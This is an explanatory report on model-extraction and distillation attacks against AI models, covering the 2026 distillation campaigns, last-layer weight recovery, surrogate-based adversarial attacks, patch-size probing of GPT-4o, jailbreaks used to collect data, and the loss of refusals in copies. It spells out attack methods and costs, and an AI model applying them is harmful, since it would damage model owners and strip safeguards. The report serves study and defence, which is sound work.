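Most copying of abilities uses distillation. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) as a way for developers to compress their own models. A small student model learns from the probabilities of a large teacher as well as from the correct labels. *KDExplainer* (2021) writes the objective as

minimise α · CE(correct label, student) + (1 − α) · KL(teacher, student)

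CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the student gives the correct label a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

Before computing the KL term, the developer softens both sets of probabilities by dividing the underlying scores by a temperature τ. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph scores of 5 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". With τ = 1, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1%, which add little to the label "dog". With τ = 4, they become 57%, 27% and 16%, so the student also learns that the animal looks more like a wolf than a car, which it could not learn from the label alone.

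An outsider usually has no correct labels and can't set the temperature, so they can only train the copy to match the teacher's outputs. That was enough for Knockoff Nets, an attack on image classifiers that Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz published in 2019. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its labels mean. The attacker sends the target pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, records the probabilities it returns and trains a freely available network to reproduce them.

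The targets included classifiers for bird species, indoor scenes and diabetic eye disease, so most of the pictures were unrelated to their tasks. The pictures still worked, presumably because a bird classifier's output for a picture of a lamp reveals something about the shapes and colours it responds to. *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that the copy could have a different architecture, provided both networks had started from pre-trained ones. This condition is important because it meant the copier's network could already process images fairly well and only had to learn the target's speciality.

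Using real photographs also requires fewer queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Knockoff Nets needs thousands, whereas attacks that generate their own pictures need millions. Researchers still treat Knockoff Nets as a standard attack, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it alongside the older method of training on a service's probabilities.

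A chatbot normally returns words without probabilities. The copier collects pairs of requests *x* and answers *y* and trains a model to make those answers likely:

minimise −Σ log p(y | x)

For a VLM, *x* is a picture and a question. Attackers minimised the same loss in 2023 to make jailbreak pictures, but they changed the picture, whereas a copier changes the weights of their own model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, distinguish copiers who ask about everything from those who ask about one narrow skill. They also report that some copies have outscored the original on relevant benchmarks, so a copy can have high accuracy without high fidelity.

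Commercial embedding models reveal much more than words. They turn a text into a vector that search engines use to find similar texts, and the company can't withhold the vector because it is the product. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes copies of embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere, made by training small public language models on the vectors. One copy was trained on vectors from both companies at once.

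### One layer of a commercial language model

Nobody has recovered all the weights of a large language model from its answers, and Zhao and colleagues call this impractical for models with billions of parameters. In March 2024, however, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's models and the width of others (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

A language model ends by turning an internal vector *g* into one score for each token in its vocabulary:

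z = W g

If *g* contains *h* numbers and the vocabulary has *l* tokens, W is a matrix with *l* rows and *h* columns. The width *h* is part of the model's design, and W is part of its weights. Usually *l* is much larger than *h*. In the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 8,192.

A toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sends four prompts and sees only the right-hand column.

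| Prompt | Internal vector | Scores of the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |
| 4 | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The third list of scores is the second minus the first. The fourth is twice the first plus the second. However many prompts the attacker tries, every new list will be some combination of the first two, because the model computes each list from only two internal numbers. The number of independent lists, called the rank, equals the width of the model.

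The attacker can also nearly recover W from the lists. The first two lists, written side by side as columns, form a matrix equal to W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix G. The attacker can't determine G, because a model with the matrix WG and suitably altered internal vectors would give exactly the same scores.

Computers round their numbers, so a real model's later lists are never perfect mixtures of the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much each additional direction contributed and looked for a sudden drop. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On the smallest GPT-2, which has a width of 768, it came at 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

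No company returned the full list of scores, but OpenAI's service gave probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the whole list by raising different tokens into the top five in turn. OpenAI had given permission for the attack and confirmed that the widths were right.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
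|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

In the paper's text, both attacks are reported to have worked on all five models, but according to the results table, the researchers didn't run the layer attack on the last three, to keep the weights secure. They therefore demonstrated the theft of weights on only two small, old models.

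The last layer is also a small part of any model. In the LLaMA example, W would contain about 262 million of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the model's operations stop being linear there. They also say that knowing the last layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences. For a VLM, the layer would contain none of the vision encoder's weights. The attack matters mostly because it was the first to extract precise information about a deployed model of this type, using two API options that looked harmless.

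### Descriptions of pictures as training data

An attacker can copy what a VLM can do with pictures without having its encoder's weights. They can send the VLM photographs, ask for descriptions, and train another VLM, with any encoder, on the replies.

*ShareGPT4V* (2023) is the clearest published example. It collected 100,000 detailed image descriptions from GPT-4V and used them to train a captioning model, which then described a larger set of pictures without further queries to GPT-4V. Ten volunteers compared the two models' descriptions of 100 pictures and judged them about equally good. A 7-billion-parameter VLM trained on these descriptions came first on 9 of 11 benchmarks and second on the other two, against competitors, some of them larger or trained on more data.

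The researchers also replaced part of the training captions for several existing VLMs with GPT-4V's, keeping the sources of the pictures as similar as they could. All of the models improved significantly, which is better evidence that GPT-4V's descriptions caused the gains than benchmark scores alone would be. The result is also good evidence that a fairly small number of answers can transfer useful visual ability, or at least an ability to describe pictures in the detail that raises benchmark scores.

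The practice was common among academics at the time. GPT-4 had also written LLaVA's 158,000 training examples, using captions and object positions because it received no images. A student model trained this way may also inherit its teacher's mistakes. For example, if GPT-4V describes a clock that isn't in the photograph, the student may learn to mention clocks that aren't there.

### The campaigns of 2026

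In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude on a much larger scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
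| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic doesn't say how many of Moonshot's exchanges involved pictures. The exchanges about computer use probably included screenshots as well.

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the total, but its 150,000 exchanges are still about the size of LLaVA's set of visual examples. Some were unusually valuable. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which teaches a student model how to reach answers as well as what they are. It also had Claude grade responses against a rubric, which made Claude the judge in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

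The companies reached Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China, through intermediaries and spread their requests over many accounts. Anthropic attributes each campaign "with high confidence", based on network addresses, data attached to the requests and in some cases reports from other firms. In Moonshot's case, the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was running and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The evidence is quite detailed, but it comes from a competitor that also used the report to argue for export controls on chips.

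Other American companies made similar complaints. OpenAI disclosed its own findings to a House committee, and Google described extraction attempts against Gemini, according to Just Security. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from hackers and insiders, and that distillation bypasses those defences.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory (AA26-251A), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. It alleges that the six had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. It also lists the image models Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana among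 Moonshot's targets, and alleges that Alibaba wanted help creating images and characters.

Parts of the advisory are careless. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 came out in January 2025, so those two models could only have contributed to later versions. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. None of this shows that the main accusation is false, but the individual entries need checking. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also notes that the advisory presents the government's awareness as an inference and gives no direct evidence for it.

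### How much did the copying contribute?

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July 2026. They are right that it is standard. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Anthropic calls the technique "widely used and legitimate". The American agencies say much the same. But the officials' defence doesn't address the accusations about false accounts and broken terms of use, which concern permission.

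How much distillation contributed is harder to settle. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. This is evidence that the practice is widespread, but it can't show how much weaker the Chinese models would be without it.

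The sharpest dispute was over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot had copied Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) said there was no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

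Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, objected that Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which Xia suggested would be a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). This is a strong argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but a much weaker one against the idea that it used them in the last stage of training, which needs far less data and time. If MiniMax could redirect its traffic within a day, two weeks is enough to collect a lot of answers. The September advisory repeated that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable data for K3.

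Token counts don't help much either. Billions of tokens is a tiny share of the trillions used in a large model's first round of training, but a lot for the later rounds that teach it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Training the same models with and without the copied answers, as *ShareGPT4V* did, would be the decisive test, but only the accused companies could run it on their own models.

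Chips also matter. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek's V4 model was long delayed because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei processors before returning to Nvidia's. V4 also handles only text, which a Chinese technology blogger attributed to shortages of computing power and cash. If that is right, DeepSeek still needed more computing power and money to train a model that handles images, even though it could query American models that do. Anthropic, which has its own interest in the issue, similarly argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips.

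### Making the answers less useful to a copier

The simplest defence is to reveal less, which works fairly well for weights and design. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities doesn't completely stop the attack if customers can still adjust tokens' scores. The best version without probabilities was slightly less precise and took 3.7 queries to recover each score, compared with 0.25 for the original attack. The owner can also disguise the design. Carlini and colleagues added meaningless extra dimensions to a GPT-2 model that is 768 wide, which made it look 1,024 wide to an attacker.

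A provider can try to prevent distillation by hiding its chatbot's probabilities and reasoning, but the chatbot still has to answer customers, and they can use its good answers to train another model.

Companies therefore look for copiers in their traffic. A single request to analyse data looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, look suspicious. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns and attempts to draw out reasoning. Detection is still difficult. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported across 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. One network of intermediaries ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic can point to MiniMax as a success, but it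 doesn't say how many campaigns it missed or how many innocent customers it flagged.

Limits on each account have the same weakness, since an attacker can open more accounts. Carlini and colleagues note that an effective limit would have to pool everyone's queries, which creates privacy risks, and that published methods for detecting suspicious queries have often proved easy to evade. Kratsios was more optimistic in April, arguing that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection could stop a company from copying the next American model, but it wouldn't remove the abilities of a copy that is already finished.

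A company can also alter its answers to make a copy built from them less accurate. Suppose the spam filter returns 0.60 instead of 0.818 for an email at (1, 0). The verdict is still "spam", so an ordinary customer loses nothing, but an extractor will calculate a weight of about 0.9 for suspicious words instead of 2. The copy then lets through the email at (0.5, 0.2), which the real filter blocks. An extractor can avoid this by ignoring the probabilities and using only the labels, but that takes many more queries.

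With text, what the customer needs can't be separated so cleanly from what the copier learns. The September advisory recommends subtly changing the answers, but only for suspected copiers. SecureWorld lists possible changes: shallower reasoning, different but still correct lines of reasoning, and variations in style. The company shouldn't tell the account holder, since a copier who knew would switch to another account. The advisory says that copiers test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures. Anthropic was still developing defences of this kind in February and gave no results.

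A model's owner can set a honeypot for copiers by planting something distinctive in the model's answers to suspicious accounts, such as an odd reply to a question that hardly anyone asks. If a rival's model later gives the same reply, the owner has evidence of copying. A more aggressive honeypot plants a flaw that makes the copy fail on certain inputs. A honeypot may fail if the copier filters the data or trains on several companies' models at once, as all six companies in the advisory allegedly did in some form. Proof of copying may help in court, but it comes after the rival has already gained the model's abilities.

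Silent changes can hurt honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 99% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It would flag about 23,800 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so roughly three in ten flagged accounts would belong to honest customers, who would get worse answers and never find out. SecureWorld raises the same concern. Now that the government has publicly recommended the practice, any company that uses a model heavily may wonder whether it is getting the real one.

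## How the two attacks differ, and where one serves the other

A company that discovers an evasion attack, such as a jailbreak picture, can filter the picture out or retrain the model so that the attack stops working. If a rival has extracted a copy of its model, the company can close the rival's accounts, but the copy keeps running on the rival's computers. The two attacks differ in most other practical respects too, but each can help an attacker carry out the other.

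| | Evasion | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A wrong, forbidden or hijacked response | The model's abilities, weights or design |
| Victim | Whoever relies on the response, or suffers from its use | The model's owner |
| What the attacker keeps | The response, and an input that may work again | A working copy, or facts about the original |
| Test of success | A judge decides whether the response is what the attacker wanted | The copy does the job well, or agrees with the original |
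| Queries to the target | Often one, or hundreds if the attacker has to probe | Hundreds for a small classifier, up to millions for a large model's abilities |
| What gives it away | An odd input or a harmful answer | A pattern across many queries and accounts |
| Remedy | Retrain the model, filter inputs and answers, restrict what agents can do | Reveal less, close accounts, take legal action |

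An evasion attack can succeed with a single malicious image, so a provider may catch it by examining one input or answer. Extraction usually takes many queries that each look ordinary, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss it. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts.

Much of the work against extraction therefore resembles fraud prevention. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types it says people most often set up fraudulently. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. Vassilev and colleagues point out that differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single training record, doesn't guarantee protection against extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model.

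A provider that can't recall a copy of its model can still ask the government to punish whoever copied it. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of those responsible for extraction and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security.

Some cases don't fit the table neatly. Evasion can do permanent harm. If a picture causes a model to delete email, blocking that picture afterward won't restore the email. The developer of an open model can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. An attacker who uses trial and error to evade a closed model may send hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which are probably easier to spot than the varied questions used to copy a model.

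### A copy to practise on

Vassilev and colleagues write that model extraction is "often not an end goal but a step toward other attacks", because an attacker who knows the weights can use white-box methods. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed on commercial services that an approximate copy can be enough for this.

They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on them without revealing its design. The classifier was 95% accurate. The researchers then attacked it as outsiders who could see only the label it gave to each picture. They needed a surrogate, and training one on random noise labelled by MetaMind didn't work, probably because noise looks nothing like digits. So they began with 100 or 150 pictures of digits and made new ones from them:

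x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_label(x))

Here F is the surrogate and F_label is its score for the label that MetaMind gave to *x*. The formula shifts every pixel by a small step λ in the direction that raises this score. This concentrates the queries where the output is changing, which is where the surrogate has the most to learn. MetaMind labelled the new pictures, the researchers retrained the surrogate, and the process repeated. Each round doubled the set, so 100 pictures became 6,400 after six rounds.

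Papernot and colleagues then used the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate. MetaMind misclassified 84% of the resulting images when the surrogate's training had started from 150 digits in a standard test set, and 79% when it had started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 out of 255. Black-and-white digits stay legible under that much change, but researchers usually allow only 8 or 16 for photographs.

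The same approach worked on classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained on the digits. With only 800 queries, the attack caused Amazon's classifier to mislabel 96% of the altered pictures and Google's to mislabel 89%.

The surrogates fooled MetaMind even though they read only 81% and 67% of digits correctly. Across the nine digit surrogates of different designs that Papernot and colleagues tested, pictures made with more accurate surrogates tended to transfer better, with a correlation of about 0.88. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless conclude that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated, because their least accurate surrogate for traffic signs did about as well as two more accurate ones.

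Adversarial images computed on a copy can even fool the target more often than images computed on the target itself. Papernot and colleagues trained a target on adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Images computed on the target fooled it 10% of the time, while images computed on a surrogate fooled it 39% of the time. Training had made the target's gradients less useful to an attacker, but the surrogate had no such protection. When they trained the target with a budget of 0.3, the surrogate's images succeeded only 1% of the time. Copying therefore defeats a defence that only hides the gradient, but not one that makes the model robust to changes of the size the attacker uses.

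*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the attack to other kinds of classifier, but these were simple models, and the researchers had supplied the training data for the commercial ones. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that the Google service attacked in the 2016 paper was meant for customers' own data, whereas Google had trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data. It also cites an attack on the image service Clarifai that used ready-made surrogates and sent no queries to the target. In that attack, only 18% of pictures optimised towards a chosen label transferred.

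Ready-made surrogates have improved enough since then that attackers targeting VLMs rarely need to train their own. Extraction can still help them learn how the target processes an image before the image reaches its encoder.

### How GPT-4o cuts up a picture

Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, worked out models' patch sizes by asking the models to count the cells in coloured grids. A person can do this at a glance, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply at certain cell sizes.

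The cause is how the software cuts a picture into patches. If the patches are 16 pixels wide and the grid cells are 48 pixels wide, every patch falls inside one cell and contains a single colour. No patch contains an edge, so the model loses its best evidence of where one cell ends and the next begins. If the cells are 50 pixels wide, many patches straddle two cells and contain the edge between them. Accuracy should therefore fall whenever the cell width is a multiple of the patch width.

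Hu and colleagues used six-by-six grids with cells in eight random colours. They varied the cell width and recorded how often each model answered "six". They chose eight colours because with too many, a model could count the different ones in a row, and with too few, the task became too hard at every size.

Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell at 48, 64 and 80 pixels, which implies patches 16 pixels wide and matches its public settings. GPT-4.1-mini also appeared to use 16-pixel patches. Accuracy for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 dipped at multiples of 14 pixels. These regular dips showed that the models largely preserved the scale of the images they received.

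GPT-4o had no regular dips. Hu and colleagues suspected that it resized every picture to one fixed width, which changed the cell width before the software cut the patches. They therefore placed the grids in the top-left corner of a black canvas and kept the canvas the same size while the cells varied. If the canvas is *L* pixels wide, the model resizes it to *S* and the patches are *P* wide, the dips should be *T* = PL/S pixels apart. Rearranging gives the number of patches along each side:

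S/P = L/T

On a canvas 448 pixels wide, the dips came at 28, 42, 56 and 70, 14 pixels apart. GPT-4o therefore divides a picture into 448/14 = 32 patches per side. With 32 patches, the spacing should be 15, 16 and 17 pixels on canvases 480, 512 and 544 pixels wide, and the researchers found all three. The extra canvases were necessary because a spacing of 21 fitted the 448-pixel results at least as well as 14.

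Thirty-two patches per side could mean a 448-pixel picture with 14-pixel patches, a 512-pixel picture with 16-pixel patches, or other combinations. To choose between them, Hu and colleagues sent GPT-4o each picture at an arbitrary size, then resized the picture to each candidate width and sent it again. Resizing to the width GPT-4o already uses should change its answer least. Between 512 and 448, only the 512-pixel version matched the original answer in 320 cases, and only the 448-pixel version did in 109. The 512-pixel version also matched clearly more often than the 480-pixel and 544-pixel versions, while 448, 480 and 544 did about equally well. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o uses 512-pixel pictures and 16-pixel patches.

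A sweep of about 40 cell sizes with 1,200 pictures each takes 48,000 queries. Hu and colleagues say that 200 pictures per size are enough to reveal the pattern, so a sweep takes about 8,000 queries and costs $10 to $50. For GPT-4o, the method required a separate sweep for every canvas. It could also fail on a system that crops pictures according to their content or resizes them at random.

They then used the result for evasion. Suppose π_A is the target's way of preparing a picture, π_B is another model's, F₁ to F_N are the surrogates, and ℓ is the loss, which is low when the attack works. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget that solves

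minimise Σᵢ [ℓ(Fᵢ(π_A(x + δ))) − α · ℓ(Fᵢ(π_B(x + δ)))]

The first term makes the attack work after the target's resizing, and the second, with weight α, makes it fail after the other model's resizing. The perturbation therefore ends up in details that survive only the target's resizing.

Hu and colleagues used three public surrogates, a budget of 8 out of 255 and a set of 1,000 photographs. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4.1 judged that the target had described the attacker's chosen category instead of the real one. The table gives the success rates in percent.

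| Perturbation optimised for | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No particular model | 78.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.5 | 18.5 |

The stolen information raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o by eight percentage points, but the attack already worked on nearly 80% of pictures without it. On Claude 3.7 the gain was five points, and the attack still failed more than 80% of the time. The attack's selectivity is more novel than these gains. A picture that fools GPT-4o but usually not Claude could get past someone who checks suspicious pictures with a different model.

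The optimisation uses only each model's image preprocessing, so the patch size in the paper's title seems to have mattered mostly as a clue to the 512-pixel input. Hu and colleagues suggest that providers vary the preprocessing at random or use patching methods that preserve edges. Monitoring for this kind of probing should also help, since few customers send thousands of coloured grids.

### Jailbreaks used for copying

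An attacker extracting a model can train the copy only on answers the model gives. If the owner has trained the model to withhold its reasoning or refuse certain subjects, that material will be missing from the answers to ordinary queries, but a jailbreak might obtain it.

The White House alleged in April 2026 that this was happening. A memo by Michael Kratsios accused copiers of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the copiers as cracking into American networks, which is a different offence because distillation requires only an account, even a fraudulent one.

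It is unclear how much jailbreaks contributed. Anthropic's account of the campaigns, published two months earlier, doesn't mention them. The closest it comes is describing how DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. Most of what the companies wanted, such as coding and tool use, is work Claude does for any paying customer, so they wouldn't have needed a jailbreak to get it.

### Adversarial pictures that identify a copy

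Model owners can also use evasion methods to check whether another model was copied from theirs. An adversarial picture depends on the details of the model it was made for, so an unusual response to it can serve as a fingerprint. *SIF* (2026) traces this idea from image classifiers to VLMs, where an owner optimises a picture to trigger a distinctive answer and then shows it to a suspect model. The owner needs only ordinary query access to the suspect model.

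The difficulty is that a copier usually trains the model further, which can erase the response. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*, addressed this for people who take an open model, retrain it and deny where it came from. They chose rare pairs of questions and answers that no model would produce by accident, and optimised pictures to make LLaVA-1.5 give those answers. While they optimised each picture, they also changed a working copy of the model to resist it:

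min over *x*, max over Θ, of L(F_Θ(x, q), a)

Here *x* is the picture, Θ the model's weights, *q* the question, *a* the rare answer and L the loss on that answer. Each step changes the picture to make the answer more likely and changes the weights to make it less likely. A picture that still produces the answer despite these weight changes should also work after ordinary retraining. The released model stays unchanged, so the owner can make fingerprints after publishing it.

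Wang, Tang and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 on six datasets, including paintings, mathematics and molecular diagrams. After light retraining, 55% of their pictures on average still triggered the right answer, compared with 3% of ordinary adversarial pictures. After full retraining, the figures were 52% and 2%. An owner can test hundreds of pictures, so a match on half of them would be strong evidence if unrelated models almost never match.

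Poor transfer hinders an attacker but helps an owner who wants to use adversarial pictures as fingerprints to recognise a model's descendants. The jailbreak pictures that Schaeffer and colleagues tested had much effect on other models only if these were near-copies. The same property probably makes these fingerprints useless against most distillation. A company that trains its own model on Claude's answers never has Claude's weights, so a picture tuned to those weights would be unlikely to work on the copy.

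*Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one method for both attack and protection. The method optimises an image until the model produces a chosen text, and it worked about 90% of the time on four open VLMs. The image acts as a jailbreak if the chosen text is the start of a compliant answer, or as a watermark if the text is a mark of ownership.

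### Do copies lose the original's safeguards?

Anthropic says that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to build biological weapons. Kratsios goes further in his memo, writing that copying lets the companies "deliberately strip security protocols". The experiments mostly concern safeguards lost through neglect rather than removed deliberately.

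A copy is certain to lose some of the original model's safeguards, because it doesn't include the filters that the company runs around the model. Whether it keeps the model's own refusals depends on the copier's training data. If the copier collects only helpful answers, the copy gets no examples of refusing.

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested this on Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They sent it 48,000 harmless medical questions and used 25,000 of the answers to train Llama 3 8B, for about $12. An automatic judge then rated all three models' answers to harmful medical requests, and the table gives the percentage rated unsafe.

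| Model | 50 handwritten requests | 5,000 generated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron (the original) | 66 | 49 |
| Llama 3 before training | 46 | 48 |
| The copy | 86 | 65 |

The copy was clearly less safe than either of the other models, but Meditron had little safe behavior for it to learn. Jahan and Sun also report that Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the handwritten requests, which is hard to reconcile with 66% unsafe answers unless the judge flagged many refusals as unsafe.

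It is also doubtful that the copy closely resembled Meditron. The abstract claims "strong fidelity", but on one of the two measures of similarity in meaning, the copy's answers were less like Meditron's than those of Llama 3 before the experiment's training. On the other, they were only slightly closer. The experiment may mostly show that training a model on thousands of helpful answers weakens its refusals, whoever wrote them.

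Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) report a comparison that can check this in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They distilled three larger models into smaller ones from the same families, using harmless instructions, and also trained the smaller ones on the same data without a teacher. The table shows each model's attack success rate (%) on the test where distillation weakened its refusals most.

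| Student and test | Before | After distillation | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

For Gemma and Qwen, ordinary training did as much damage as distillation, so learning from another model wasn't the main problem. But distillation did more damage to Llama than ordinary training did. On AdvBench, none of the distilled models complied with more than 6% of the harmful requests.

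The damage also depended on formatting. The figures above come from training with the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Without those markers, distillation raised Gemma's rate only to 19.2% and left Qwen's almost unchanged, though Llama's still rose to 29.8%. Budathoki and colleagues used the teacher's probabilities, which someone copying a commercial chatbot normally can't get.

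Someone copying a model can train the copy to have safeguards. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a teacher model with safety built into its early training corrected a Llama student model's own answers token by token. Training on a mix of safety prompts and ordinary instructions made the student both safer and more useful than training on safety prompts alone. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found mixed effects from distilling reasoning models. Stereotyped answers rose from 5% to 11% in one test, but in another the distilled models leaked private information 50% of the time, compared with 97% for ordinary instruction-trained models.

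Copies therefore tend to become less safe when nobody works to prevent it, and the same can happen to any model retrained on harmless data. Anthropic's prediction is reasonable as a default. It applies less to a company that does its own safety training after copying, and these experiments can't show whether the accused companies removed anything deliberately. The experiments also used much smaller models than Claude, and they tested only text, so they don't show what happens to refusals about pictures.

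If a capable copy does lose its refusals, extraction can also make evasion unnecessary, because someone who would need a jailbreak to get an answer from the original can ask the copy directly.

### Sorting attacks by aim

These connections would make it nearly useless to classify attacks by technique. Papernot and colleagues used adversarial-style changes to choose extraction queries, model owners optimise images to expose copies, and someone copying a model may use a jailbreak to collect training data. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting attacks by aim, though some techniques then appear more than once. For example, they list prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse.

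Sorted this way, the attack on MetaMind was an extraction followed by an evasion. The extraction succeeded when the surrogate had learned enough of MetaMind's behaviour to be useful, and the evasion succeeded when MetaMind misread a digit. Either could have failed while the other succeeded. A jailbreak used for distillation is also judged both by whether the target model gave the withheld answer and by whether a model trained on such answers improved. An owner who checks a suspect model with a fingerprint uses an evasion technique to identify a copy, not to misuse the model.

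The distinction also matters when a provider decides what to protect. Preventing extraction would have stopped Papernot and colleagues, who had no other surrogate. It would have hindered Hu and colleagues much less, since they fooled GPT-4o 78.5% of the time with public surrogates before using anything they had extracted.
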